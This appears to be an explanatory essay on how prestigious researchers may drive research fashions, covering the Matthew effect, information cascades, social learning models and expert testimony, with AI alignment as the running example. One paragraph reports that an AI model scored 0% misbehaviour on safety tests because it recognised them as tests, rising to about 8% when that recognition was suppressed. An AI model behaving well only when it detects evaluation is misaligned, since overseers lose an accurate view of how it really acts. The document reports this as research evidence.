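# Do a few high-status researchers set off research waves? Opinion leaders and the Matthew effect in science and AI alignment

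## Status, credit and topic waves in science

Research topics gain and lose popularity, and the shifts often coincide with the choices of a few well-known people. Since the 1960s, sociologists have studied how a scientist's standing affects the credit and attention their work receives. Economists have studied when it makes sense to copy other people's choices. Both bodies of work are relevant to AI alignment, a young field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. A small number of laboratories and non-profits employ many of the field's most widely read researchers.

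Around the start of December 2025, a Google DeepMind team working on mechanistic interpretability announced a change of direction. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team wrote that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards narrower safety problems on which it could measure progress with existing models. It called on other researchers who shared its goals to do the same. Neel Nanda (2025) presented the change to an audience the day after the announcement, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

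A doctoral student halfway through a reverse-engineering project must now decide whether to continue. The student can check some of the evidence the Google DeepMind team offered. For instance, the team described how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on safety tests because it recognised them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a single direction, linked to that recognition, from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method despite years of investment. They break a network's internal activity into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a readable meaning. But the student cannot check everything the team saw during its own disappointing projects, and must judge how much weight to give the team's choice to leave this work. The student also has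 to consider where the jobs and collaborators will be next year. One reason Google DeepMind gave for the change was that models had become far more capable, which the student might have noticed without any announcement.

Commenters on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about whether to follow the team's change of direction. One feared that the team's style of reasoning steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind important discoveries. Another welcomed the change and attributed the older programme's long dominance partly to a "genius worship culture".

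### Merton on credit and attention

Discussions of such cases usually start with the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) draws mainly on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, and also on the diaries, letters, notebooks and biographies of other scientists. Its subject is status, meaning the esteem in which others in the field hold a researcher or team, as distinct from the quality of any one piece of their work. Status and quality can differ even when judges make no mistakes, because the number of honours is limited. The French Academy had forty seats, so Descartes and Molière never held one. The Nobel prize likewise passed over Mendeleev and Gibbs.

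The laureates repeatedly said that the world "tends to give the credit to [already] famous people". Merton found this pattern in two kinds of case, one of which was joint work, where readers remember the name they know. One laureate in medicine admitted that when none of the authors' names were familiar, he would look for the senior person thanked at the end and associate the paper with that person's laboratory. Other laureates tried to protect junior colleagues by leaving their own names off papers or moving them to the end of the list, but had little hope that it would help.

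The other kind of case is independent discovery by two people of unequal rank. A laureate described a man who had an idea but could not persuade anyone to run the experiment. Three others later ran it and won the Nobel prize. A physicist had, when young, watched a famous man get credit for something the physicist had also worked out, and now suspected that he himself was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton named this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more. Eminent scientists get more credit and attention than unknown ones for comparable work.

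The word "comparable" matters in that definition because, if eminent people simply do better work, their larger share of credit needs no special explanation. Merton explained in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that he had therefore relied on joint papers and double discoveries, where the contributions are as near to equal as one can hope to find. He also reported that the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby had published two papers back to back in 1966, with the order of their names reversed in the second. The paper with Lewontin's name first drew about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby's first drew about 310. Lewontin was already well known to the population geneticists who made up the audience. The comparison is suggestive, but the less cited paper described a method and the other applied it to natural populations, so the difference in content may explain part of the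 gap.

Merton thought the laureates credible in their interviews because they were describing their own unearned advantage, which answers the suspicion that they spoke out of resentment. The interviews do not show how common or how large the effect is, since a few dozen prize-winners can recall striking cases without knowing what is typical. Merton's own conduct was another case. He acknowledged in 1973, and again in 1988, that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that the original paper should have carried both their names.

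The laureates in Merton's 1968 paper talked about whether it was fair to give eminent scientists extra credit. Merton also asked how this habit affects communication in science, and proposed that a finding becomes more visible when a high-ranking scientist introduces it. Scientists cannot read everything, so they look for cues such as the author's name. In one study he cited, any one chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. A study by the American Psychological Association traced 15 to 23 per cent of psychologists' behaviour in choosing articles to who wrote them. This attention reinforces itself, because a reader who expects an eminent author's paper to matter reads it more carefully and gets more out of it.

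As Merton said, there was little direct evidence for this hypothesis in 1968. He cited a survey in which Stephen and Jonathan Cole asked more than 1,300 American physicists whether they knew the work of 120 colleagues. On average, 85 per cent knew the work of a given Nobel laureate, compared with 17 per cent for a physicist without awards, but those figures describe whole careers, which differ in quality. Stephen Cole later came closer to testing the hypothesis. Merton reported that Cole compared physics papers of roughly equal quality and found that those by authors with higher reputations were cited somewhat sooner. However, Cole measured quality by later citations, which reputation may also have increased.

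### Cumulative advantage

Merton's later paper helps distinguish the Matthew effect from cumulative advantage, though people often use "Matthew effect" for any process in which the rich get richer. The Matthew effect concerns the recognition that a particular piece of work receives. In cumulative advantage, early recognition brings resources and attention that make later recognition more likely. Either can occur alone. For example, a committee that judged every paper with perfect fairness could still produce cumulative advantage if it gave the winner of the first round a better laboratory for the second.

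Merton gathered figures on the resulting inequalities. In 1981 ten universities received 28 per cent of the $4.4 billion in federal support for academic research in the United States. Five universities, with under 3 per cent of the country's faculty members, employed 49 per cent of the future American laureates who worked in universities when they did their prize-winning research. These figures fit both cumulative advantage and good hiring. Evidence on change over a career is more informative, and it was mixed. Paul Allison and colleagues followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists and found that inequality in the number of papers grew as a cohort aged, but inequality in citations did not.

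Merton also asked why the gaps do not widen for ever, and suggested reasons that he admitted were speculative. Talented young people may leave a department crowded with eminent researchers, poorer universities can concentrate their money on one field, and governments may spread funds for political reasons. He also allowed that the performance that starts the process may come from ability or chance. A researcher's high status today could therefore reflect unusual judgement, early luck or both.

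### Signals, leaders and cascades

Most of Merton's evidence concerns who gets credit and who gets read, which is separate from whose lead other researchers follow. He did touch on following when he credited Freud with focusing many psychologists on ideas that others had also hit upon. Discussing who follows whom, and how wisely, requires some terms from economics.

Walkers reach an unmarked fork on a muddy hillside one after another, each with a hazy memory of a guidebook. The memory is a private signal, meaning one person's information about how good a choice is, which others cannot see directly. A signal's accuracy, which economics papers call precision, is the probability that it points to the correct choice, so an accuracy of one half is no better than a coin toss. The first two walkers each remember that the route goes left, and they leave footprints. The third remembers that it goes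 right, but sees two sets of prints, reasons that two memories outweigh one, and goes left. The fourth sees three sets of prints and also goes left, as do the walkers who follow.

This is an information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices regardless of their own private signals, so their choices add no new information. Forty sets of prints look like overwhelming evidence, but they reflect only two walkers' memories. The effective number of opinions is two, because that is how many independent judgements would carry as much information as the forty correlated ones.

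An opinion leader is a person or team whose visible choices shift the choices of many others. Hikers choosing between two paths on a hillside might follow a single set of footprints if they were left by someone in a mountain guide's jacket. Whether this is wise depends on whether people who wear that jacket remember the route better than others do. If a landslide blocks the right-hand path, everyone goes left, including the guide, and a latecomer who sees the guide at the head of the crowd may wrongly conclude that the guide led it there. The landslide is a common cause, an outside event that moves both leaders and followers.

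The research counterpart of the crowd is a topic wave, which is a rapid rise, often followed by a fall, in the number of researchers working on one topic. Mechanistic interpretability has had such a rise, growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin.

### How alignment researchers learn what others are doing

How much followers can learn from a researcher's reasons depends on what the researcher writes down and where. In alignment, much of this writing never reaches a journal. OpenAI's *Hello World* describes the staff's blog as a lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carries short research reports. A commenter from Google DeepMind, writing under *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, said that the group mostly posts its informal work directly on two web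 forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In one such post, months before the wider change of direction, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in the interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler classifier at spotting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and that they were cutting back their basic research on the tool. They did not think the material was a good fit for a paper.

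The Alignment Forum is the more selective of the two sites. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working professionally on alignment was not enough to join. People were likely to be invited only once several members were excited about their work, so established researchers decided both who belonged and which outsiders' work appeared there. The same page recommended four introductory series of posts to newcomers. One reader who arrived in late 2021 reported starting with the first, finding it a confusing introduction, and not realising for a while that there was anything important to read beyond the four. Later commenters pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability.

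Many groups also publish a research agenda, a statement of which problems a person or team thinks are worth solving and why. For the third edition of its yearly map of technical AI safety, Arb Research went through the year's alignment preprints, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter, and named people working on many of the agendas. The compilers acknowledged that they mostly captured work already clear enough to write a paper about, and that they left out privately circulated documents. People who see those documents can therefore notice a wave before it shows up in public. Some announcements introduce the people before the research, as when the founders of Resolution, a new alignment organisation, listed their names and previous jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere before making their detailed case for its approach.

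Fellowships connect agendas to newcomers more directly. MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley and London, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its *Summer 2026* programme, its largest until then. Fellows apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors and built around a research agenda. Mentors differ in how much choice they then give fellows. In the stream descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, a biosecurity mentor offered wide latitude, while the mentors of a stream on AI scheming said they would set the high-level direction themselves.

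### Why status may count for more in a new field

Readers have little need of an author's name when they can judge the work directly, but in alignment that is often hard. The organisers of the planned Alignment journal complain that traditional journals don't know the field's literature well and that conference reviewers are rushed. Online posts appear quickly, but they often lack deep expert review "for anything but the very most popular work". If posts become popular because their authors are well known, experts will find those authors' errors and leave other people's work unreviewed. The organisers intend to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper, which suggests they think careful reading is scarce.

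The way this field publishes gives good reason to expect people in it to lean on status, although nobody measured whether they did in these cases. Whether they should is less obvious. The lack of feedback that makes newcomers look to the leaders also leaves the leaders without a way to find out when they are wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving its scores on the standard measures of how faithfully the tool reproduced a network's activity. The team wrote afterwards that six months of the field's work had taught it little about whether the approach would deliver what it hoped. An outsider who copied the team during those months would have been following strong researchers who had little evidence about whether their approach would work. However, anyone can read objections to the team's new direction directly beneath its announcement,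 which most journals don't offer.

### Four views of how leaders matter

One view is that a few prominent researchers start a wave by choosing a topic early and others copy them, so the topic's popularity is soon almost no guide to its worth. A more favourable view is that researchers have good reason to follow senior colleagues, who are better judges of problems. Merton also argued that when a science is too large to read in full, it benefits if the contributions of its eminent members spread fast. Others think that leaders steer researchers through money, jobs and coordination, so people join a topic for the funding, mentors and colleagues it offers, whatever they privately think of it. The most sceptical view is that a new model or tool moves the whole field, and leaders get credit for a wave they did not cause because observers remember the most famous person who joined it.

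These views disagree on three questions. The first is whether status reflects good judgement. If it mostly reflects early luck, the main argument for deferring to high-status researchers fails. The second is whether leaders cause topics to grow or the topics would have grown anyway. The third is whether followers adopt leaders' beliefs or respond to incentives. The student with the half-finished project might abandon it because the team's choice had changed their mind about reverse-engineering, or because nobody was hiring for it any more, and the two decisions would look the same from outside.

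## The view that leaders start waves that carry little information

One respected person's choice can set the direction of a whole field even if everyone in it is rational and nobody cares about fitting in. The best-known account of how this can happen is *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The three economists wrote mostly about fashions, medical fads and politics, but they thought their argument applied to science too. Very few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, and even physicists cannot study the case for every major theory, so the economists expected a theory's success to depend on the reputation of its early supporters.

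### The model with two choices

Suppose that researchers decide one after another whether to take up a new topic. At the start, the topic is equally likely to be worth their time or not, and its worth is the same for everyone. Each researcher has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each also sees what earlier researchers chose, but not their signals. Researchers gain nothing from others working on the same topic.

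The first researcher has only a private signal and follows it, so everyone else can infer the signal from that choice. If the second researcher's signal agrees, the second makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second researcher chooses at random.

If the first two researchers both took up the topic, the first must have had a favourable signal. The second probably did too, but may have had an unfavourable one and joined on a coin toss. If the third then has an unfavourable signal, on this evidence the topic still has about a 57 per cent chance of being worthwhile, so the third joins anyway. The third would have joined with either signal, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision, and a cascade has begun. If the first two had both stayed away, a cascade of rejection would have begun. If they had split, their signals would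 have cancelled and the third would have been in the first researcher's position.

Cascades start quickly. With accuracy p, the chance that the first two researchers split, so that no cascade starts, is p(1 − p), or 21 per cent here. Each further pair multiplies that chance by the same number, which leaves about one chance in 2,400 of no cascade after ten researchers. The chance that the cascade is the right one is p(1 + p) / 2(1 − p + p²), or 75.3 per cent, so a field of ten thousand people does only about five percentage points better than one person working alone. Three researchers with the same accuracy voting by secret ballot would be right 78 per cent of the time, so by that measure the field has fewer than three effective opinions. Eleven researchers voting this way would be right 92 per cent of the time.

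*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares a field where people see only each other's choices with one where they see everybody's signals and so eventually get the answer right. However accurate the signals are, people who see only choices get less than half of the improvement over working alone that seeing all the signals would bring. When signals are 70 per cent accurate, they get less than a fifth.

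The order in which people choose also matters. If the first two signals are favourable and the next two unfavourable, everyone takes up the topic, but if the same four signals arrive in the opposite order, everyone rejects it. Two fields with equally good evidence could therefore make opposite choices. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives tonsillectomy as a possible example. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies supporting the practice, and in the late 1960s and the 1970s they did so six times as often in New England as in Sweden. Local cascades could explain a difference that large, but so could differences in training or in how doctors were paid.

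### A leader who is slightly better than everyone else

The cascades described so far took two people to start. In a result headed "Fashion Leaders", Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that one person is enough if that person is known to be the best judge. If the first researcher's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, the second researcher follows the leader even when their own signal disagrees, because it is weaker evidence. The third researcher therefore learns nothing from the second's choice and also follows the leader, as does everyone after them. The whole field is then right exactly when the leader is, which is 71 per cent of the time.

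If the leader's accuracy is 69 per cent instead, the second researcher has slightly better evidence than the leader and acts on it. Later researchers can then infer two signals instead of one. The first two researchers are both right 48 per cent of the time, and everyone else follows them. They disagree 42 per cent of the time. The third researcher then uses their own signal, and the field ends up right in about three-quarters of those cases. Overall, the field settles on the right answer 80.4 per cent of the time.

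So when the leader's accuracy falls by two points, the field's rises by more than nine. Among the followers, only the second researcher does worse, with a 70 per cent chance of being right instead of 71. If everyone copies the leader at once, the leader has to be about 80 per cent accurate for the copying not to make the field less accurate. A leader who has pooled the judgements of many colleagues might well be that good. A leader who is only a slightly better judge than the others is not, yet everyone still has good reason to follow. The threshold drops to about 75 per cent if the comparison is with a field of exact equals who toss coins when their evidence balances.

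Copying also means that researchers make the same mistakes. If they ignored one another, about 70 per cent would choose correctly about the topic and 30 per cent wrongly, so a large field would have people on each side. If they all copy a leader who is right 71 per cent of the time, there is a 29 per cent chance that everyone is wrong and nobody is working on the alternative.

A leader can start a wave without being a better judge than anyone else if forming an opinion takes effort. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes equally accurate researchers who must each make a small effort to get their own evidence. Once the first has done so and chosen, the second has no reason to make the effort. Evidence that agreed with the first choice would change nothing, and evidence that disagreed would only balance it, so following the first researcher would still be as good as any other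 choice. The same reasoning applies to everyone after that. This is probably the strongest argument for the view, because forming an independent opinion about a research topic can take months. It depends on newcomers being unable to get much better information than the leader had. A doctoral student who could settle the question with a weekend's experiment would have good reason to run it.

### Why the best informed tend to choose first

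None of this would do much harm if the best-informed people chose last, because the others would have revealed their signals by then and the best-informed could overturn a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues thought the best-informed were more likely to choose first. Waiting lets people learn from others' choices, but delay has drawbacks, and the best-informed person has the least to learn and so the least reason to wait.

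The 2021 survey describes a model by the economist Jianbo Zhang in which people choose when to act and don't know how accurate the others' information is. People with better information wait less, so the first to act is the best informed. Everyone else realises this and follows immediately, so a long quiet period ends in a rush based on one person's information.

Many topic waves begin this way, with years of little interest and then a sudden crowd, but a common cause such as a new tool could produce the same pattern. Zhang's argument also depends on the first mover being the best informed. A researcher might move early for other reasons, such as spare money or overconfidence, and followers who took the early move as a sign of knowledge would be mistaken.

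### Letting junior people speak first

If leaders who speak first silence everyone else, one remedy is to have them speak later. In capital cases before the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, the lesser judges gave their opinions first. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) examines how well such rules work. In its model, experts on a committee speak in turn and care only about looking well informed. An expert whose signal contradicts what the committee already has good reason to believe concludes that the signal is probably wrong and keeps quiet about it to protect their reputation. These experts therefore behave like the researchers in a cascade, but for a different reason.

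A signal with 70 per cent accuracy gives odds of 7 to 3, and the odds from independent signals multiply. Two people with such signals who agree therefore give odds of about 5.4 to 1, and three give almost 13 to 1. An expert with 90 per cent accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1, so the expert outweighs two such people but not three. When such an expert speaks first to a committee of people with 70 per cent accuracy, nobody else's statement is informative, even if all of them privately disagree with the expert. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved this for any committee whose best member speaks first, unless that member's signal outweighs all the others combined.

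Letting the juniors go first does not always solve the problem. In one of their examples, four experts, A, B, C and D, have accuracies of roughly 63, 64, 74 and 83 per cent. A, B and C privately favour a project and D is against it. The three favourable signals together give odds of about 8 to 1 for the project and D's gives 5 to 1 against, so on the pooled evidence the committee should go ahead.

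If they speak in order from the least to the most accurate, A and B both speak in favour, which brings the odds to 3 to 1. C's signal has a strength of only 2.8 to 1, too weak to reverse those odds, so C would speak in favour whatever the signal was, and the others learn nothing from C's opinion. D then speaks against the project, and the committee wrongly rejects it. If D speaks third and C last, D's objection turns the odds against the project, C's opinion becomes informative again, and the committee goes ahead.

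The paper also shows that with five or more experts of nearly equal ability, there may be no speaking order that brings out all the useful information, because once the first two agree, no single person can outweigh them. Replacing a member with a better-informed one can make the committee's decisions worse, even with the best speaking order.

Committees often do better when everyone writes down an opinion before hearing anyone else's. In the basic version of the model, this reveals every member's signal if the committee starts with no leaning either way. Writing opinions down first works less well when the members already lean one way. It can also do worse than open discussion when experts know how good they are, because someone who contradicts the previous speaker is then more likely to have strong evidence.

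A laboratory can collect written opinions before its director speaks, but nobody has the authority to make a famous team announce its plans after the rest of its field. Similarly, Bikhchandani and colleagues thought in 1992 that it might be best for the least accurate people to decide first, but found it hard to see how that order would arise by itself.

### When people share their opinions

In the cascade model, people see each other's choices but have to guess at the opinions behind them. A leader might matter less if everyone shared their opinions openly and often. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) studies a model in which people do share their opinions this way. Everyone starts with an independent estimate of some quantity, such as how much a research method will achieve, and the estimates are right on average but noisy. In each round,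 people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of those they listen to, usually including their own. If the network connects everyone and opinions don't swing back and forth forever, all the estimates approach a single consensus.

That consensus is a weighted average of people's initial estimates, and a person's influence is their weight in that average. It depends on who listens to them, how closely, and how influential those listeners are. Golub and Jackson proved that, as the group grows, the consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, part of that person's initial error remains in the consensus however large the group becomes.

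Imagine a leader whom every follower trusts with half of their weight, while the other half goes evenly to the followers themselves. The leader listens too, and gives half of their weight to the followers together and keeps half for their own opinion. If the leader's influence is s, the followers' combined influence is 1 − s, and

s = ½s + ½(1 − s).

The solution is s = ½. The leader's first estimate makes up half of the final consensus whether there are ten followers or ten thousand. If everyone's first estimate is equally noisy, the consensus of a very large field is about as accurate as the average of four independent estimates, so the effective number of opinions is four. The leader in this example is quite open-minded, but still has this much influence because each new follower gives the leader a fixed share of attention.

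A group can fail Golub and Jackson's strict standard and still judge well, though. Suppose that each follower gives the leader's opinion a tenth of their weight, and the leader listens entirely to the followers. The leader's influence is then one eleventh, however large the field becomes. The consensus never reaches the truth exactly, but with ten thousand people it would still be about as accurate as the average of 120 independent opinions. In this model, a leader needs a large share of attention to seriously damage the group's judgment.

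The people in the model are also naive, in that they don't allow for hearing the same opinion more than once. A student might read a famous researcher's post, then hear its argument from a supervisor who has read it and from a colleague who got it from the supervisor. If the student counts that as three opinions, the famous researcher gets too much weight. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) extended the idea to people who form their views one after another. It found that in most natural networks, the order alone gives some people too much influence for the group to learn the truth.

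Whether unequal influence does harm depends on who has it. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves that a group's estimate improves when its more accurate members have relatively more influence, and gets worse when they have less. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) models people who give extra weight to whoever has the most connections. The more strongly they do this, the less well the group pools its information. Attention to high-status researchers could have either effect, depending on whether their status reflects accuracy or popularity.

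### How well research fits the assumptions

Researchers rarely have only two options. They can divide their time among several topics, and these finer choices reveal more about what they believe. In the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the field's errors shrink towards zero as the number of options grows. But adding only a few options can make things worse. Suppose researchers whose signals are 70 per cent accurate can also give a topic half their time, and large misjudgements do much more harm than small ones. The first researcher then splits their time whatever their signal was, so everyone else learns nothing and does the same. When signals are very weak, going from three options to forty-nine does not help.

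Researchers can also leave a topic after working on it for a few years. Enough evidence from their own projects should eventually expose a bad topic, but it may not lead anyone to a better one. The survey describes a case in which everyone sees the results of every choice. One option is worth either plus or minus 1, and another is worth either plus or minus 2. If early signals favour the first option and it pays 1, people have no reason to risk the second, and they may never find out that it would have paid 2. Similarly, a topic with respectable results could keep researchers away from a better one.

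Some researchers may also have stronger evidence than others, and a few may find a result so clear that they would act on it against any crowd. If private signals can be arbitrarily strong, the field eventually gets the answer right, although it may take a very long time. Even a newcomer who is only modestly better informed than the leader can break a cascade. The crowd following a leader with 71 per cent accuracy adds nothing to the leader's evidence, so a researcher with 75 per cent accuracy and a contrary signal has good reason to go the other way.

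The most doubtful assumption is that people see others' choices but not their reasons. Alignment researchers publish agendas, experimental results and long explanations of why they changed direction. If everyone could see all the evidence behind every earlier choice, wrong cascades would not last.

But it matters whose reasons become public. In the model with two choices, everybody can already infer the leader's signal from the leader's choice, so publishing it would add nothing. When followers copy the leader, their choices don't reveal what they knew. A researcher who reads a famous team's agenda, has doubts about it and joins anyway has little reason to write the doubts down. Objections in the comments on an announcement, such as those on the Google DeepMind team's change of direction, may therefore do more to prevent a cascade than the announcement's arguments.

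Outside the model, knowing the leader's reasons does help, because readers can't tell from a choice alone whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. A published experiment lets them check. If a respected team turns out to have made its choice on a hunch, a reader with contrary evidence can give that choice less weight.

Partial openness does not rule out wrong cascades, however. In one version of the model in the survey, each person sees all the earlier choices and the private signal of the person just before them, yet wrong cascades still form and sometimes last forever. The same happens if people can get a predecessor's full reasoning with a little effort, because at some point the earlier choices look convincing enough that asking no longer seems worth the trouble. Scientists who have time to read only a tiny fraction of their field's papers are in a similar position.

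Published reasons therefore weaken the result most for experienced researchers, who can check an argument quickly, and least for newcomers, who have the most to learn and are least able to judge. Published reasons also make it unlikely that a leader with a one-point advantage could permanently set a whole field's direction. Bikhchandani and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their prediction that the first person is entirely decisive is "often unrealistic". They suggested that under more general assumptions the first person would instead have disproportionate influence, which is much more plausible for research.

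### How such a wave would end

A wave that rests on little information should also be easy to stop. In the model with two choices, one public signal slightly weaker than a single person's private signal is enough to make the next researcher reconsider, even after thousands have joined. With private signals of 75 per cent accuracy, a field of a thousand people settles on the right choice 81 per cent of the time if there is no public evidence. One public signal per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86 per cent, and ten raise it to 98 per cent. Even a rumour that circumstances have changed can reverse a crowd's choice. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the better choice changes with a probability of 5 per cent, but the crowd changes its behaviour more than 9 per cent of the time, so a topic can go out of fashion without becoming less worthwhile.

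This fragility helps distinguish cascades from some other causes of conformity. When people join a topic because it offers jobs and collaborators, each new arrival makes the topic more attractive and the wave harder to stop. In a cascade, later arrivals add no information, so a cascade with a thousand followers is no harder to stop than one with ten. If researchers stay with a topic after clear and widely read evidence against it, a cascade among rational people is a poor explanation.

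A wave could be harder to reverse if people misjudge how much others have copied. The 2021 survey describes work by the economist Aislinn Bohren in which some people decide without looking at anyone else, and the rest have to guess how common such people are. If their guess is roughly right, they eventually find the truth, but if it is far too high, they mistake imitators for independent judges and may become more and more certain of the wrong answer as the crowd grows.

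## The view that following senior researchers is well informed

Researchers who follow a senior colleague may be acting on much better information than the cascade model assumes. In that model, a leader with 71 per cent accuracy can get a whole field to follow, and the field gains almost nothing, but the leader has only one private signal, slightly better than anyone else's. A senior researcher's choice of topic may draw on the judgements of many colleagues and on experiments that nobody outside the team has seen.

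### Eminent names as a guide to reading

Merton's argument for paying attention to eminent names starts from the observation that research papers get few readers. He cited a study of what psychologists read in the first couple of months after a journal came out. About half the research reports in the core journals were read or skimmed by 1 per cent of psychologists or fewer, and none by more than about 7 per cent. One laureate said that a student gets too little credit if the supervisor signs the student's paper, but that the paper may go unread if the supervisor doesn't.

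Merton suggested that one announcement of a discovery by an established scientist might be as visible as several independent announcements by unknown ones. Several announcements make the field more likely to learn of a discovery, because if one paper is overlooked, another may be noticed. He called the idea tentative and proposed testing it on discoveries made independently by people of very unequal rank, to see whose version others cited sooner and more widely.

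A well-known name is a useful guide only if the researcher is selective about what to publish. Laureates often said they had scrapped papers that fell short of their own standards. The biologist Seymour Benzer recalled that his colleague Max Delbrück wrote to Benzer's wife, asking her to tell Benzer to stop writing so many papers, and that he did stop. A referee for a physics journal wrote that more people would read one prolific author's papers if he wrote fewer of them.

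Reading eminent people first is also safer than believing them, because a reader who starts with a famous author's paper can still conclude that it is wrong.

Lesser-known researchers lose out when reviewers defer to status. The Royal Society rejected John Waterston's paper on the speed of molecules as "nothing but nonsense", and Fourier waited 13 years for the French Academy to publish his work on heat. In another of Merton's cases, a committee of the British Association turned down a paper by Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. The committee may have been snobbish, but it may also have reasoned that a strange argument deserves a second look when it comes from someone who is usually right. Merton thought this kind of deference held science back, but admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees practised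 it.

### Credit in proportion to benefit

Scientists generally regard the Matthew effect as unjust, including those who gain from it. But in *The role of the Matthew effect in science* (2006), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the effect allocates credit fairly if credit is a reward for benefiting society. He reasons that other people benefit from a discovery only once they rely on it, and that they rely on it more readily when they trust the person who made it.

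Suppose a famous chemist and an unknown one each report the same new reaction, and ten laboratories want to build on it. The laboratories would trust the famous chemist's report and start immediately, but would first spend a year repeating the unknown chemist's experiment. The two papers are equally good, but the famous chemist's paper saves each laboratory a year. If credit depends on how much a paper helps other researchers, the famous chemist should get more of it. This would also explain why laureates feel uneasy about their extra credit, since they compare the two papers and see no difference.

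The defence depends on whether the famous chemist deserves the trust. If famous chemists' results fail as often as other people's, laboratories that skip the check will sometimes waste more than the year they hoped to save. The argument also takes existing habits of trust for granted. The unknown chemist's paper is less useful partly because nobody will rely on it, so a researcher could lose credit because other people are prejudiced.

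Trust is harder to justify for research topics than for chemical reactions. The ten laboratories will find out fairly soon whether the reaction works, and if it doesn't, they can trust the chemist less next time. Someone who follows a leader into a new alignment topic may wait years for a comparable test.

### What one endorsement can contain

A leader might ask five colleagues whether a topic is worth pursuing and go with the majority. If the colleagues judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, all five are right 17 per cent of the time, four are right 36 per cent and three 31 per cent. The leader is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold of roughly 80 per cent where copying a leader stops making a field less accurate. A newcomer who disagrees with the leader, and whose own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, should still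 think the leader has a 69 per cent chance of being right.

This example is a small case of the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) starts from this theorem to study voters who influence one another. If an odd number of independent voters choose between two options, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty. A leader who consults widely could therefore be far better informed than any of the people consulted.

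Outsiders who see only the leader's decision don't know how the colleagues divided. In 44 per cent of cases they split three to two, and the majority is then right only 70 per cent of the time, no better than one colleague alone. In 17 per cent of cases all five agree, and they are then right almost 99 per cent of the time. A leader who announced the split along with the decision would help followers a great deal.

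Leaders may also have evidence that nobody else can get. Staff at AI companies can study models before release, and they know which of their own projects failed. They may be unable to publish what they learned, or may not think it worth writing up, but they can still act on it by moving to another topic. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes corporate research as increasingly dominant and recommends giving outside researchers more access to data on how deployed AI systems behave. Until they have that access, outsiders must partly infer what companies know from what company researchers work on. This is unreliable, because a team might drop a topic after a decisive failure or because its best engineer left.

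A prominent researcher also has a reputation to lose. If a famous team backs a bad topic, many people will remember, so the team has good reason to check its evidence before announcing anything. But concern for reputation can make people hide what they know, as it did for Ottaviani and Sørensen's committee members. This concern probably encourages care when results will soon show who was right, but agreeing with colleagues is safer when researchers will be judged for years only by what those colleagues think.

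### When a second endorsement adds evidence

Even if one senior researcher's endorsement is good evidence, endorsements from ten might not be much better. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) explains why in *Experts*, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but anyone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from them.

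Goldman derived a general condition from the rules of probability. Once someone knows that a leader believes a claim, a follower's agreement adds evidence only if

P(follower agrees | leader believes it and it is true) > P(follower agrees | leader believes it and it is false).

A blind follower agrees with the leader whether a claim is true or false, so both probabilities are 1 and the condition fails. It also fails for someone who agrees with the leader only 80 per cent of the time, if that figure is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of the leader.

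Suppose instead that a colleague reads the leader's arguments closely, and agrees 90 per cent of the time when the leader is right and 45 per cent of the time when the leader is wrong. If the leader is right 70 per cent of the time, the odds that the leader's claim is true are 7 to 3 before the colleague responds. The colleague's agreement doubles the odds to 14 to 3, which raises the probability from 70 to about 82 per cent. The agreement therefore adds evidence even though the colleague relied heavily on the leader.

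Goldman describes two ways people can agree with a leader without merely deferring. They can reach the conclusion without the leader's help, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or they can start from the leader's reasons, look for objections the leader never considered, and agree only after answering them. A large group that does neither may deserve less weight than a small group of more reliable and independent people. For example, Goldman says creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

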